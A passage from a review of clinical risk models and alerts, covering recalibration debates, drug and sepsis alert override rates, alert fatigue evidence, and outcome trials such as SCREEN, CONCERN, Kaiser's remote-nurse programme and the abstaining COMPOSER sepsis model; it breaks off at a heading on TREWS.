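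A detector with plenty of data can instead find differences too small to matter. An error changes a decision only when it moves the predicted risk across the treatment threshold, so Davis, Walsh and Matheny want detectors to give more weight to errors near the threshold. They say that deciding which errors matter clinically is still an open problem. They also warn that the ratio of observed to expected events can hide drift, because errors in opposite directions may cancel.

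Detectors also can't distinguish drift from a model's success without further information. Ansari and colleagues describe an earlier detector, tested in simulation, that became less effective as clinicians trusted the model more. Hospitals most need to know whether a model is still accurate when clinicians use it heavily.

### The case against routine recalibration

Swaminathan and colleagues object to "reflexive recalibration", adjusting a model as soon as it proves miscalibrated without asking why. They imagine a cancer recurrence model developed at hospital A that is miscalibrated at hospital B, where pathologists grade tumours differently. Hospital B then recalibrates it. Whether the original or the recalibrated model is better depends on facts about pathology that are not in the calibration data.

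| How hospitals grade tumours | Better model |
|---|---|
| A's method is typical and B's is unusual | The original, in most hospitals |
| B's method is typical and A's is unusual | The recalibrated one, in most hospitals |
| Both methods are common | Whichever matches the hospital's method |
| Three methods are common | Whichever matches, with a third model for the third method |
| A's method is typical and B is about to adopt it | The original, even at B |

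They think using the recalibrated model automatically would cause harm if hospital B's method is unusual or about to change, and would give worse results than necessary if several methods are common. Knowing the cause also helps other hospitals, because a finding that the model underestimates risk wherever pathologists use a certain method applies to any hospital that uses it, not just to B as a corrected intercept would.

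They also doubt that "local" recalibration has a clear meaning. "Local" could mean a ward, a city or a continent, and patients in London may have more in common with those in Paris than with those in north-east England. About 5,000 American hospitals have an intensive care unit, many with fewer than five beds, and validating a sepsis model separately at each would be impractical.

The argument is convincing about exporting a recalibrated model to other hospitals, but less so about using it at B. If B's grading is unusual and will stay that way, the recalibrated model is still the right one for B's patients. Of the five situations, only an imminent change at B makes recalibration harmful there, and B would learn of it by asking its pathologists. Waiting for a full explanation can also do harm, because a score that overestimates risk can lead to worse decisions than no score, as Van Calster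 and Vickers showed. Swaminathan and colleagues accept much of this. They do not oppose recalibration itself, and they think even a partial understanding of the cause is enough for an informed adjustment.

The strongest support for their position comes from models that change their own outcomes. When treatment prompted by a model lowers the event rate, recalibrating to the new data would lower the model's predictions, just as it would if the disease had become rarer. Only someone who knows what clinicians did with the predictions can tell that this change would be a mistake.

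### Who has to maintain a model

*A Scoping Review of AI/ML Algorithm Updating Practices* (2025) found that only 9% of 390 studies of clinical models stated an intention to update the model or a method for doing so. Almost all of these models were still in research, so many will never need updating, but a hospital that adopts one will often have to plan its own updates.

According to Davis, Walsh and Matheny, the licence for a purchased model can forbid local recalibration, and the vendor may not document how it trained the model. If calibration decays, a hospital under such a licence can only report the problem, wait for a new release or switch the model off. Users of a language model also depend on its vendor, since a new version may state its confidence differently. Some owners do update their models regularly. The American College of Surgeons revises its surgical risk calculator about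 twice a year and displays a banner describing the changes.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has published guiding principles that address maintenance of the software it regulates as medical devices. One set, from 2021, covers good machine learning practice, including monitoring after release. Another, from 2023, covers predetermined change control plans, in which a manufacturer describes intended updates in its first application for approval so that it does not need new approval for each one. Van Amsterdam and colleagues criticise both sets because the recommended monitoring focuses mostly on predictive performance, which would not reveal a harmful self-fulfilling prediction. They want regulators to look at changes in treatment and patient outcomes as well, and they regard a randomised trial as the best test of whether a model is safe.

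## Records of how clinicians respond to alerts

An accurate, well-calibrated score cannot help a patient if the clinician dismisses it. Hospital record systems log each alert and the click that closes it, so researchers can count very large numbers of dismissals. Most of these counts concern medication alerts, which appear when a prescriber orders a drug that could interact with another, trigger an allergy or be unsuitable for the patient's kidney function. These alerts usually follow fixed rules and include no probability, but the prescriber, like a nurse looking at a sepsis alarm, must decide whether the warning is one of the few that matter.

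Van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2006), in *Overriding of drug safety alerts in computerized physician order entry*, reviewed 17 papers and found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, pooled studies of drug-interaction alerts and estimated an override rate of 79.8% (95% interval 73.0% to 86.7%). Rates in individual studies ranged from 55.4% to 95.7%. The two reviews cover different mixtures of alerts, but there is no sign that clinicians have become much more willing to follow them.

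### When an override is the right decision

A prescriber may override an alert because the patient has taken the two drugs together for years, or because the recorded allergy is a mistake. To find out how often overriding is justified, researchers ask pharmacists or doctors to read the patient's record and judge each override against written criteria. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) covers 23 studies of overriding, many of which included such judgements.

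| Type of alert | Alerts overridden | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 46% to 95% | 63% to 100% |
| Drug interaction | 56% to 96% | 0% to 95% |
| Dose | 82% to 97% | 44% to 89% |
| Drug unsuitable for older patients | 2% to 87% | 14% to 57% |
| Kidney function | 74% to 97% | 27% to 88% |

Doctors' behaviour alone can't explain a range of 0% to 95%, because hospitals run different alerts under the same name and researchers write different criteria. Reviewers within each study agreed closely (kappa values of 0.79 to 0.97, where 1 is perfect agreement), but they were applying the same criteria, so their agreement doesn't show that the criteria were right.

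The share of overrides judged appropriate also depends on which ones are reviewed. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* took eight drug-interaction overrides from each of the 62 primary care prescribers who overrode most often. Even in this group, reviewers judged 68% of the 496 overrides appropriate. The other 158 included 34 drug combinations that risked serotonin syndrome, a dangerous excess of serotonin, and 26 that could damage the heart. In *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, only 29% of 289 overrides of kidney alerts were appropriate, and most of those involved a temporary dip in the patient's kidney function.

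Inappropriate overrides seem to be dangerous. Five of the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed looked for injuries caused by medicines, and all five found an increase after inappropriate overrides. But such evidence is scarce. Only five of the 44 studies in the review by O'Sullivan and colleagues assessed patient outcomes.

### What a logged click leaves out

The log contains a click and sometimes a reason. According to Poly and colleagues, the most common reasons are "will monitor" and that the patient has tolerated the drug before. A clinician may choose "will monitor" because they plan to do so, or because it is the quickest option on the menu. *Evaluation of overridden drug utilization review (DUR) alerts* reports 93,010 alerts that pharmacists at nine outpatient pharmacies overrode in three months. For 89.4% of them, the only reason in the log was "Clinician Reviewed".

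Interviews give a better idea than logs of why clinicians dismiss alerts. In *End user experience of a widely used artificial intelligence based sepsis system*, clinicians said they dismissed Epic's sepsis alert when it conflicted with their own assessment, when they were busy with something urgent, when the patient belonged to another team, or when someone was already evaluating the patient for sepsis. The log records the same dismissal in every case, even though in the last one the patient is already getting the care the alert recommends. Clinicians also complained that they could not review the patient's data without leaving the alert window, so a doctor who closed the alert to check on the patient might look the same in the log as one who ignored it.

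Clinicians also commonly complain about the timing of alerts. One participant in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, a 2026 interview study, dismissed alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's chart because "I intend to view their chart with a very specific goal". Other participants felt little fatigue because they had stopped relying on the alerts, so a survey that asked only about fatigue would make those alerts seem harmless. *Evaluation of sepsis CDS tool knowledge and utilization among graduate medical trainees*, a survey of doctors in training, found that many thought sepsis alerts disruptive and unhelpful, but we can infer little from this about what they do when an alert appears.

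Some responses to alerts are not recorded as overrides. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a 2026 review, found mostly negative effects in 30 of 48 studies that examined alerts from wearable monitors. In some hospitals, staff had deliberately switched the alarms off.

A log also can't show what would have happened without the alert. A doctor who accepts a sepsis alert and orders antibiotics might have ordered them anyway. Another may override a drug warning but watch the patient more closely because of it, so the alert helped even though the log records it as a failure.

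### Too many alerts, or too many useless ones

A high override rate can reflect clinicians' judgment of the alerts as well as fatigue, though people often treat it as proof of fatigue. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one that defined how to measure fatigue. They argue that fatigued clinicians would dismiss all types of alert at similar rates, so if the rates differ by type, clinicians are probably judging the alerts, perhaps wrongly. They would count only a sustained fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline as fatigue, and few studies have measured such a baseline.

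Responses to alerts might fall for two main reasons. One is overload: clinicians receive more alerts than they have time or attention for, so they miss important ones. The other is loss of trust: clinicians learn from repeated or uninformative alerts that this kind of warning rarely matters. Removing almost any alerts should help if the cause is overload, but if it is distrust, a hospital has to remove the useless ones.

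Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, looked for both kinds of effect in the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City. The records included about 1.3 million reminders, for example to give a vaccine or order a diabetes test, and 326,000 drug alerts. The typical clinician accepted 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug alerts. Ancker and colleagues divided the explanations slightly differently. They treated uninformative repeats as part of overload, and compared overload with desensitisation, in which clinicians gradually respond less to an alert as it becomes familiar.

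Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder per visit, and 10% less likely for each rise of five percentage points in the share of reminders that were repeats for the same patient within a year. Clinicians with more patients and visits were no less likely to accept reminders. The study also tracked six new reminders month by month. Desensitisation should have made acceptance peak early and then decline, but only the flu vaccine reminder showed this pattern, probably because patients seen late in the season had often had the vaccine elsewhere.

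These results fit both overload and distrust, but low acceptance could also cause the extra reminders rather than result from them. A vaccine reminder need not reappear once the patient has had the vaccine, while one the clinician declines may reappear at the next visit. Clinicians who accept few reminders would then receive more of them, and more repeats, even if the repeats had no effect on their behaviour. The same problem affects the kidney alerts described above. Prescribers who triggered more than 20 of them overrode 90.5%, compared with an average of 70% among those who triggered fewer, but a prescriber who keeps renewing the same drug will keep triggering the same alert.

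Earlier studies had mixed results on whether the number of alerts affects how clinicians respond. Ancker and colleagues cite one in which the only factor associated with inappropriate overrides of drug-interaction alerts was the number of noncritical alerts that arrived at the same time. In a randomised trial of public health messages, each additional message per week reduced by 41% the odds that clinicians remembered the content. But van der Sijs and colleagues found no relation across studies between the number of alerts and the share overridden.

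The clearest evidence that an alert's information affects how prescribers respond comes from *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice*, which covers 2,361 alerts about patients whose genes make them slow to break down certain painkillers. Prescribers overrode 60% of the alerts when the patient already had a painkiller of this type on record, but only about 4% when the patient did not. They probably learned little from a warning about a drug the patient had already taken. The acceptance rate stayed between 60% and 66% in every year from 2020 to 2024, so the alert did not become less effective over time.

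Clinicians may respond less to some alerts as they become familiar. Ancker and colleagues describe an alert that asked doctors to recruit patients for a clinical trial. The response rate fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. Doctors may find a request to help with research easier to ignore than a drug warning. Overall, the evidence that clinicians ignore uninformative alerts is stronger than the evidence that they simply get used to alerts.

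### Responding as often as the alarm is right

Laboratory research may help explain how clinicians respond to alerts. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, tested how people respond to alarms that are sometimes false. About 90% of the subjects matched their response rate to the probability that an alarm was true. If three alarms in ten were true, they responded to roughly three in ten. The rest responded to all of the alarms or none.

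If clinicians do the same, we would expect them to override 80% of alerts when one in five is worth following. "Fatigue" would then be a misleading name, because the clinicians would have learned accurately how often the alerts are worth following. They would often override alerts from good detectors too, since even very sensitive detectors often have a low PPV, as Getty, Swets and colleagues noted in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* (1995).

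In the earlier example, 40 of 1,000 patients on a ward have sepsis, and the alarm fires 120 times, correctly for 24 patients. Staff who match their response rate to the alarm's 20% PPV respond to 24 of the 120 alerts. If they can't tell true alerts from false ones, about 5 of those responses go to patients with sepsis and 19 to patients without. They avoid about 77 needless checks, and each time they ignore an alert, they have a four-in-five chance of being right. This is a sensible way for someone with limited time to treat a typical alert. But about 19 of the 24 patients the alarm correctly identified get no response, and the alarm missed another 16, so about 35 of the 40 patients with sepsis get no benefit from it.

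Matching is also worse than responding to every alert if staff have time to respond to more of them. At the 10% threshold used earlier, matching gives fewer than 3 net true positives, compared with about 13 for responding to every alert.

Clinicians can do better than these figures because they know things about the patient that the alert does not use, and their overrides are often appropriate. This knowledge helps least with a patient who has sepsis but does not yet look ill. The clinician sees no reason to treat that patient's alert differently from the ones they override, though an early warning would be most valuable for this patient.

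### Responses to sepsis alerts

A widely repeated figure suggests that staff ignore most sepsis alerts. Mirugwe (2026), in *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, writes that staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13% of the Epic Sepsis Model's alerts in 2023, citing a 2024 comparison of early warning scores. The figure goes back at least to a webinar described in AgileMD's *Sepsis Alliance Webinar Recap* (2024). Jennifer Johnson, a nurse practitioner at Yale New Haven Health, reported there that the model had fired more than 140,000 alerts across the system in the first ten months of 2023, about 460 a day, and that staff had acknowledged 13% of them.

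AgileMD sells eCART, the warning score that Yale adopted instead. Its co-founder Dana Edelson opened the webinar and was the first author of the 2024 comparison. The 13% is a health system's own count, published by a company with an interest in it, and the recap does not define "acknowledged". The figure is reasonable evidence that most alerts got no recorded response, but it does not show that staff neglected 87% of the patients, because a nurse could have checked a patient without clicking and several alerts for one patient would have counted separately.

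The model's 12% PPV at Michigan was calculated per patient, whereas the Yale figure was calculated per alert. A smaller share of alerts would have been correct, so the two figures are not good evidence of matching.

Johnson also reported that nurses completed a sepsis screen or recorded how worried they were for over 90% of high eCART scores. Yale had given nurses a specific task when the score rose and tracked whether they did it, so the better response may be due as much to the routine as to the software.

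At some children's hospitals, a sepsis alert is meant to prompt a huddle, a brief team discussion of whether the child has sepsis. *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) compared visits to two emergency departments before and after nurses began receiving this kind of alert. Among children with sepsis, the average time to the first antibiotic fell from 112 to 102 minutes (p = 0.05), and the first rapid infusion of fluid came about 17 minutes sooner. The improvements suggest that staff acted on some alerts, but treatment times don't measure how many alerts led to a huddle, and care may have been improving anyway.

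*Sepsis prediction in hospitalized children* reports how often staff responded to a similar system on inpatient wards. There were only 264 alerts, and staff completed 89% of the huddles. The large difference from Yale has at least two possible causes. These staff received far fewer alerts, and they had a defined task to perform together.

A high acknowledgement rate can also be misleading. In *Development and Implementation of an Automated Electronic Maternal Early Warning System*, nurses on an obstetric unit acknowledged more than 99% of 2,643 alerts. For 52% of the alerts, they selected the option stating that the doctor already knew and treatment was under way. For another 28%, they said they would notify the doctor, and somebody was most likely to learn something new from these alerts.

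### Measured effects of reducing alerts

Repeats are an obvious place to start cutting alerts. They made up about a quarter of the reminders and a third of the drug alerts that clinicians received in Ancker and colleagues' study. In the children's intensive care unit described in *Barriers and facilitators to effective electronic health record-based sepsis screening*, just over half of the sepsis alerts were repeats. The painkiller study proposes a "snooze" that would silence its alert for a year, which seems fairly safe for a genetic risk because it stays the same. But a patient's risk of sepsis can change within hours, and in the Boston simulation described earlier, an eight-hour mute silenced alerts that would have come at the right time. The obstetric unit chose a shorter interval of 30 minutes and required at least two warning signs before an alert appeared.

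Hospitals can also retire irrelevant alerts. Ancker and colleagues cite a children's hospital where pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after it did so, which means the share of alerts they accepted doubled from 7% to 14%. However, removing half of the alerts, all ones that pharmacists had been overriding, would double that share even if pharmacists treated the rest exactly as before. A better test would be whether clinicians act on more of the alerts that matter, which override rates don't measure.

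An alert that most clinicians override may still be useful to some. For example, a warning that a kidney specialist doesn't need may stop a surgeon from making a mistake. In *Turning Off Frequently Overridden Drug Alerts*, Van der Sijs found it problematic to turn off drug-interaction alerts for a whole hospital, because physicians differ in their knowledge of drugs and departments differ in how closely they monitor patients.

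The usual way to reduce alerts from a risk score is to raise its threshold. *Alert to Action* describes how the Ochsner health system sorted patients into four levels of sepsis risk and interrupted clinicians only for the top two. A higher threshold also misses more cases, so it helps patients only if the benefit of better staff responses to the remaining alerts outweighs the harm from the additional missed cases.

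Grading alerts by urgency avoids some of this loss, because less serious alerts can still appear without interrupting anyone. Clinicians respond at least modestly to severity. In the painkiller study, they accepted 70% of alerts for patients with the slowest drug breakdown and 61% for those with an intermediate rate. The most forceful grade is a "hard stop", which blocks the order. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a 2025 review, found that most alerts improved prescribing. But it also describes a near-hard stop on combining warfarin, a blood thinner, with a common antibiotic. The stop delayed treatment for four patients who needed it immediately.

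The last remedy is to send alerts to a separate team whose job is to check them. At WellSpan Health, remote nurses receive the sepsis alerts, assess each patient's data and work out a response with bedside staff, according to AHRQ's *Remote Response Team and Customized Alert Settings Help Improve Management of Sepsis* (2023). False alarms still take up the remote nurses' time.

Sending alerts to a different clinician at the bedside may achieve less. Ancker and colleagues found that nurse practitioners were about four times as likely as physicians to accept drug alerts, but the acceptance rates were only 0.9% and 0.2%. A randomised trial listed by Syfrah, a website that tracks clinical trials, was designed to compare how soon sepsis treatment begins when alerts go to the nurse, the prescriber, both or neither, with a planned enrolment of 12,284 hospital patients. The patients assigned to no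 alerts provide a comparison group, which alert logs lack.

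## Outcome studies of alerts tied to a planned response

Before switching on an alert, some hospitals decide who will receive it, how that person should check the patient and what happens next. Several studies have measured deaths after such deployments. Most report fewer deaths, but few of the studies are randomised.

*Effectiveness of automated alerting system compared to usual care* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) pooled 36 studies of sepsis alerts, some with a planned response and some without. In the 30 non-randomised studies, the relative risk of death with alerts was 0.69 (95% interval 0.59 to 0.80). In the six randomised trials it was 0.85 (0.61 to 1.17), so the apparent benefit was half as large and could have been chance. Zhang and colleagues then combined the two groups, using the non-randomised results as the starting point, and got 0.71, which looks precise mainly because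 the weaker, non-randomised studies dominate it.

### SCREEN: a three-sign rule on Saudi wards

The six trials had between 142 and 1,123 patients each. *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards* (Arabi, Alsaawi and colleagues, 2024) reports the SCREEN trial, which had 60,055 patients in five Saudi hospitals. SCREEN used a simple score called qSOFA, which gives a patient one point each for low blood pressure, fast breathing and reduced alertness. Two points within 12 hours set off the alert.

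The trial's protocol, *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients* (2021), describes the planned response to an alert. The bedside nurse saw a pop-up with instructions to notify the medical team and record that a doctor had received the message. A doctor who opened the patient's file saw another pop-up, with a request to assess the patient and a yes-or-no question about whether the patient's condition fitted sepsis. Answering "yes" silenced the alert for 24 hours and "no" for 12, while "remind me later" brought it back the next time the doctor opened the file. The charge nurse got a notification on a mobile device. Managers could see the share of alerts with a recorded response and received a report every two weeks.

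SCREEN used a stepped-wedge design. All the wards began with the alert running silently. Every two or three months, five more wards, in random order, switched to visible alerts, until every ward had them. According to the trial summary by Critical Care Reviews, nurses acknowledged the alert for 73% of the patients who triggered one, and doctors for 72%. The alerts changed treatment, but for only a minority of the patients they flagged. Within 12 hours, 14.4% of these patients received intravenous fluids, compared with 6.8% of patients whose alert stayed silent.

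| Outcome | Visible alerts | Silent alerts | Adjusted ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital within 90 days | 3.2% | 3.1% | 0.85 (0.77 to 0.93) |
| Drugs to support blood pressure | 2.9% | 2.8% | 0.86 (0.78 to 0.94) |
| Emergency calls for cardiac arrest | 1.0% | 0.6% | 1.24 (1.02 to 1.50) |
| New dialysis or similar treatment | 4.5% | 3.6% | 1.20 (1.11 to 1.31) |
| New *C. difficile* infection | 0.6% | 0.5% | 1.30 (1.03 to 1.65) |

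In the first row, the raw death rates are practically equal, but the adjusted ratio shows a 15% reduction. In a stepped-wedge trial, most patients without the alert come from the early months and most patients with it from the later ones. SCREEN ran from October 2019 to July 2021, so the pandemic began during the trial. Among patients who triggered an alert, 11.8% of those on screened wards had COVID-19 on admission, compared with 5.2% of the others, and more of the screened patients had weakened immune systems. These differences would be expected to raise deaths in the screened group, so the equal rates may hide a benefit. The estimated size of that benefit depends on how well the statistical model captured what would have happened without alerts in the last months, when few wards were still without them.

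Sensible Medicine's *Sepsis Screening Decreases Mortality. Well, not really*, a physician's critique, calls the benefit minuscule and uses the raw difference of 0.1 percentage points to calculate that 1,000 patients must be screened to save one. This calculation is mistaken because the raw difference slightly favours the wards without alerts. The trial's adjusted estimate is one death avoided per 206 patients screened. The critique's stronger objection is that SCREEN counted only deaths in hospital, so a patient who went home on day four and died on day ten counted as a survivor. Stays were slightly shorter with the alerts.

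The last three rows of the table are worrying. *C. difficile* is a gut infection that often follows antibiotics, so more treatment could explain the increase. The rise in cardiac arrests is harder to explain if the alert prevents deaths. The adjustment may not have removed all of the pandemic's effect, in which case the mortality result could also be wrong, in either direction.

### CONCERN: a warning drawn from nurses' charting

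The CONCERN trial, published in 2025, also randomised wards. For a year, 37 units in two American health systems had the warning and 37 did not, with 60,893 hospital stays in total. The model predicts deterioration in general, using both what nurses chart and how they chart it. A nurse worried about a patient tends to check vital signs more often, add comments and withhold a drug. The software turns these patterns into a green, yellow or red mark that the whole care team can see.

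In the early Epic model, the score partly reflected clinicians' own suspicions, which was a flaw because the doctors who received the alert already suspected the problem. CONCERN uses the same kind of information deliberately. Its score reflects nurses' worry, which the doctor covering the ward that night may well not know about.

At any given time during their stay, patients on the CONCERN units died at a rate 36% lower than patients on the other units (hazard ratio 0.64, interval 0.53 to 0.78). Unplanned transfers to intensive care rose by 25% (ratio 1.25, interval 1.09 to 1.43). The two results are consistent, because staff who notice trouble sooner would transfer more patients while there is still time to help them.

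This is the strongest result of any study here. It is also the most surprising, because CONCERN had the loosest planned response and a reduction of a third would be remarkable even for a new treatment. The colour it displayed gave the team a shared picture of the patient but left the next step largely to them. Randomisation makes a general change in care an unlikely explanation. However, staff knew which units had the warning, and the model depends on charting habits that may differ in other hospitals, so a second trial elsewhere would help a lot.

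### Kidney-injury alerts and a possible harm

*Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury* (Wilson and colleagues, 2021) reports a trial that individually randomised 6,030 adults whose blood tests showed acute kidney injury, at six hospitals in the Yale New Haven system. For half the patients, a pop-up alerted the clinician to the injury and linked to suggested orders. Within 14 days, 21.3% of patients in the alert group had worsening kidney injury, needed dialysis or died, compared with 20.9% of the others.

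At the two non-teaching hospitals, 15.6% of patients died with the alert and 8.6% without it. These hospitals had only 765 of the patients, and dividing a trial's results by hospital sometimes produces a large difference by chance, but the gap was large enough to take seriously. Doctors with less specialist help nearby may have responded to the alert with treatments, such as extra fluids, that some patients were better off without, though the trial did not establish this.

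This alert reported an injury that blood tests had already shown, so false alarms were not the main problem, and it came with a next step. But acute kidney injury has no specific treatment, so finding it sooner may not give a doctor much to do. The trial is also a reason for caution about the weaker designs below, because without a randomised comparison group, a hospital where 15.6% of these patients died would probably have assumed that they were very ill.

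### Kaiser Permanente's remote nurses

Kaiser Permanente Northern California runs 21 hospitals with a shared record system. Its deterioration score is a logistic regression that estimates hourly the chance that a ward patient will die or need an unplanned transfer to intensive care in the next 12 hours. *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar, 2020) reports an AUROC of 0.82. The alert threshold is a risk of 8%. At that threshold, the score catches 49% of cases and produces one new alert a day for every 35 patients.

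A threshold that low produces many false alerts, so Kaiser sent no alerts to the ward, to limit alert fatigue. Specially trained nurses monitored the alerts remotely and reviewed the patient's record before contacting a rapid-response nurse at the hospital. One such nurse was on duty at all hours and had no regular patients. The rapid-response nurse carried out a structured assessment and called the patient's doctor, who could start a rescue protocol, arrange an urgent palliative care consultation or both. The remote nurses then followed the patient to check that these steps had happened.

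Nineteen hospitals started the programme one after another between August 2016 and January 2019. Escobar applied the formula retrospectively to patients at hospitals where it was not yet running, to find those who would have set off an alert. The same rule therefore picked the patients in both groups, which is a strength of the study. Of the patients who reached the threshold, 20.4% died within 30 days without the programme and 15.8% with it. After adjustment, the relative risk was 0.84 (0.78 to 0.90). About 8% of ward stays reached the threshold, so this equals roughly three deaths avoided per 1,000 stays.

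Only the first three hospitals started the programme in random order. The rest started in an order chosen for practical and geographical reasons, and the first four hospitals supplied 60% of the patients treated under the programme. The analysis adjusted for trends over time and for fixed differences between hospitals. But patients who never reached the threshold also had slightly fewer intensive care admissions after the programme started (relative risk 0.94, 0.89 to 0.99). Either the programme helped these patients too by freeing up staff and beds, or something else was changing in the hospitals.

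Escobar also looked for changes in care that might have saved lives but did not find them. Vital-sign checks, treatments and decisions about resuscitation were similar in both groups, though fewer patients died without a referral for palliative care. The data could not show exactly what clinicians did after an alert or when, so they might have treated patients earlier without changing the totals. Escobar concedes that a broad change in hospital culture could have saved lives instead.

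Comparing patients just above and just below the alert threshold comes closer to a randomised trial, because the two groups are nearly identical except that only the first sets off the alert. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* applied this method to 9,938 patients at one academic hospital, where an alert from Epic's Deterioration Index prompted the nurse and doctor to assess the patient together. The alert lowered the risk of a rapid-response call, a transfer to intensive care or a cardiac arrest by 10.4 percentage points.

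This largely rules out a general improvement in care as the explanation, at least for patients near the threshold. The outcome is hard to interpret, though, because staff decide when to call the team or transfer a patient. Fewer transfers could mean that patients stayed well, or that the nurse and doctor felt they had the situation under control. In CONCERN, transfers rose while deaths fell, and at Kaiser both fell, so the number of transfers alone doesn't show whether patients were better off.

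### Automatic calls to a rapid response team

When a patient's Deterioration Index reaches the highest band at RWJBarnabas Health, a New Jersey hospital system, the software alerts the rapid response team directly rather than the patient's own doctor or bedside nurse. Becker's Hospital Review reported in 2024 that RWJBarnabas first tested how often the alerts fired, adjusted them because they were too sensitive, and set the top band at a score of 60 or more.

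Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients at Risk Earlier* (July 2026) describes results for 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 hospitals. The death rate fell from 23.1% before the hospitals adopted the tool to 18.6% after, and the risk-adjusted odds of death were 18% lower. The share of stays with a rapid-response call rose from 25.3% to 37.5%, with no significant increase in transfers to intensive care.

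As a rough check, an 18% reduction in the odds of death would lower the death rate from 23.1% to about 19.8%, a fall of 3.3 percentage points. Calls rose by 12.2 points. If the additional calls alone explained this fall, more than one in four of them would have had to save a life, which is hard to believe. Some of the benefit may have come from teams arriving sooner for patients they would have visited anyway. The researchers credit a mixture of staff education, greater awareness, alerts in the record and the automatic calls. Other changes over the same years could also have contributed, since this is a before-and-after comparison.

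An older British study shows the same pattern and has the same weakness. *Effect of an automated notification system for deteriorating ward patients* (Subbe, Duller and Bellomo, 2017) reports on a system that sent abnormal vital signs straight to a rapid response team in two ward areas of a district hospital. Notifications rose from 405 to 524, and deaths fell from 173 among 2,139 patients to 147 among 2,263.

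### COMPOSER: a model that can abstain

The systems discussed so far give every patient a score, even when the patient's data are unusual or incomplete. COMPOSER, a sepsis model from the University of California San Diego, can withhold a score. Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues (2021) describe it in *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"*. They wanted to reduce false alarms for patients who differed from those in the training data because of data errors, missing tests or a change in the patient population.

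A neural network first compresses the patient's data into a short list of numbers. The software compares this list with two reference groups from the training data, one of patients with sepsis and one of patients without. The comparison uses a method called conformal prediction, which measures how unusual the new patient would be as a member of each group. In its general form, if a group has n members and k of them are at least as unusual as the new patient, then

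p = (k + 1) / (n + 1)

Suppose only two of the 99 patients in a group with sepsis are as unusual as the new patient. Then p is 3/100, or 3%, which is below a cut-off of 5%, so the new patient doesn't fit that group. If the patient doesn't fit the group without sepsis either, the model abstains and labels the case "indeterminate". If the patient fits at least one group, a second part of the model calculates the risk of sepsis in the usual way.

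At this cut-off, if new patients with sepsis resemble the reference patients with sepsis, the test will wrongly classify about 5% of them as unlike the reference group. A lower cut-off makes the model abstain less often but lets more unusual cases through.

The test detects patients unlike those in the training data, which is different from detecting patients whose outcomes are hard to predict. A patient who resembles hundreds of earlier patients, half of whom developed sepsis, is familiar, and the model will give a risk near 50%. If someone mistypes a patient's blood pressure, the patient may resemble nobody in the training data, and the model should give no score. An ordinary risk score would still give a number, with no indication that the patient was unfamiliar.

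Shashikumar and colleagues tested COMPOSER on data from 515,720 patients in intensive care units and emergency departments. It made over six million hourly predictions and abstained on about 20% of those for patients without sepsis and 8% of those for patients with it. This imbalance is useful because abstaining on a patient without sepsis can prevent a false alert. Abstaining on patients with sepsis is a drawback, though some of them would have got a score a few hours later, once more test results had come in. If a hospital displays only the alerts, a nurse who sees none can't tell whether the model scored the patient as low risk or abstained.

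The hospital switched COMPOSER on in two emergency departments in December 2022. Its alert went to the patient's nurse, who could answer that they would notify the doctor immediately, that treatment was already under way, or that they did not suspect an infection. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) compared 5,065 patients with sepsis from the 705 days before the launch with 1,152 from the 145 days after it. The in-hospital death rate was 1.9 percentage points lower than expected from the earlier period, a relative reduction of 17%. The share of patients who received the full set of recommended sepsis treatments rose by 5 percentage points.

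The interval for the fall in the death rate runs from 0.3 to 3.5 percentage points. Among 1,152 patients, that is about 3 to 40 deaths avoided, with a best estimate of 22. The period after the launch was also short, covering a single winter and early spring, while the earlier period included some of the worst months of the pandemic.

In the SCREEN protocol, Arabi and colleagues raise a subtler problem with comparing sepsis deaths before and after an alert. An alert prompts staff to look for sepsis, so they find milder cases that nobody would have counted before. Suppose a hospital has 100 recognised cases and 20 deaths. It introduces an alert that saves nobody but leads staff to recognise 25 more cases, all mild, and one of these patients dies. The death rate still falls from 20% to 16.8%, a relative reduction of 16%.

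At San Diego, the number of patients with sepsis rose from 7.2 a day to 7.9. If all the additional patients had mild sepsis and survived, the death rate would have fallen by about 10% in relative terms even if the alert had no benefit. That is somewhat over half of the reported reduction. This is a worst case, because infections are more common in winter anyway and Boussina and colleagues adjusted for differences between patients. SCREEN avoided the problem by counting deaths among all ward patients, and Kaiser did so by choosing patients by their score.

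The study also can't show what effect abstention had. Testing that would require comparable departments to use a version of COMPOSER that always gave a score.

### TREWS: comparing prompt and late responses

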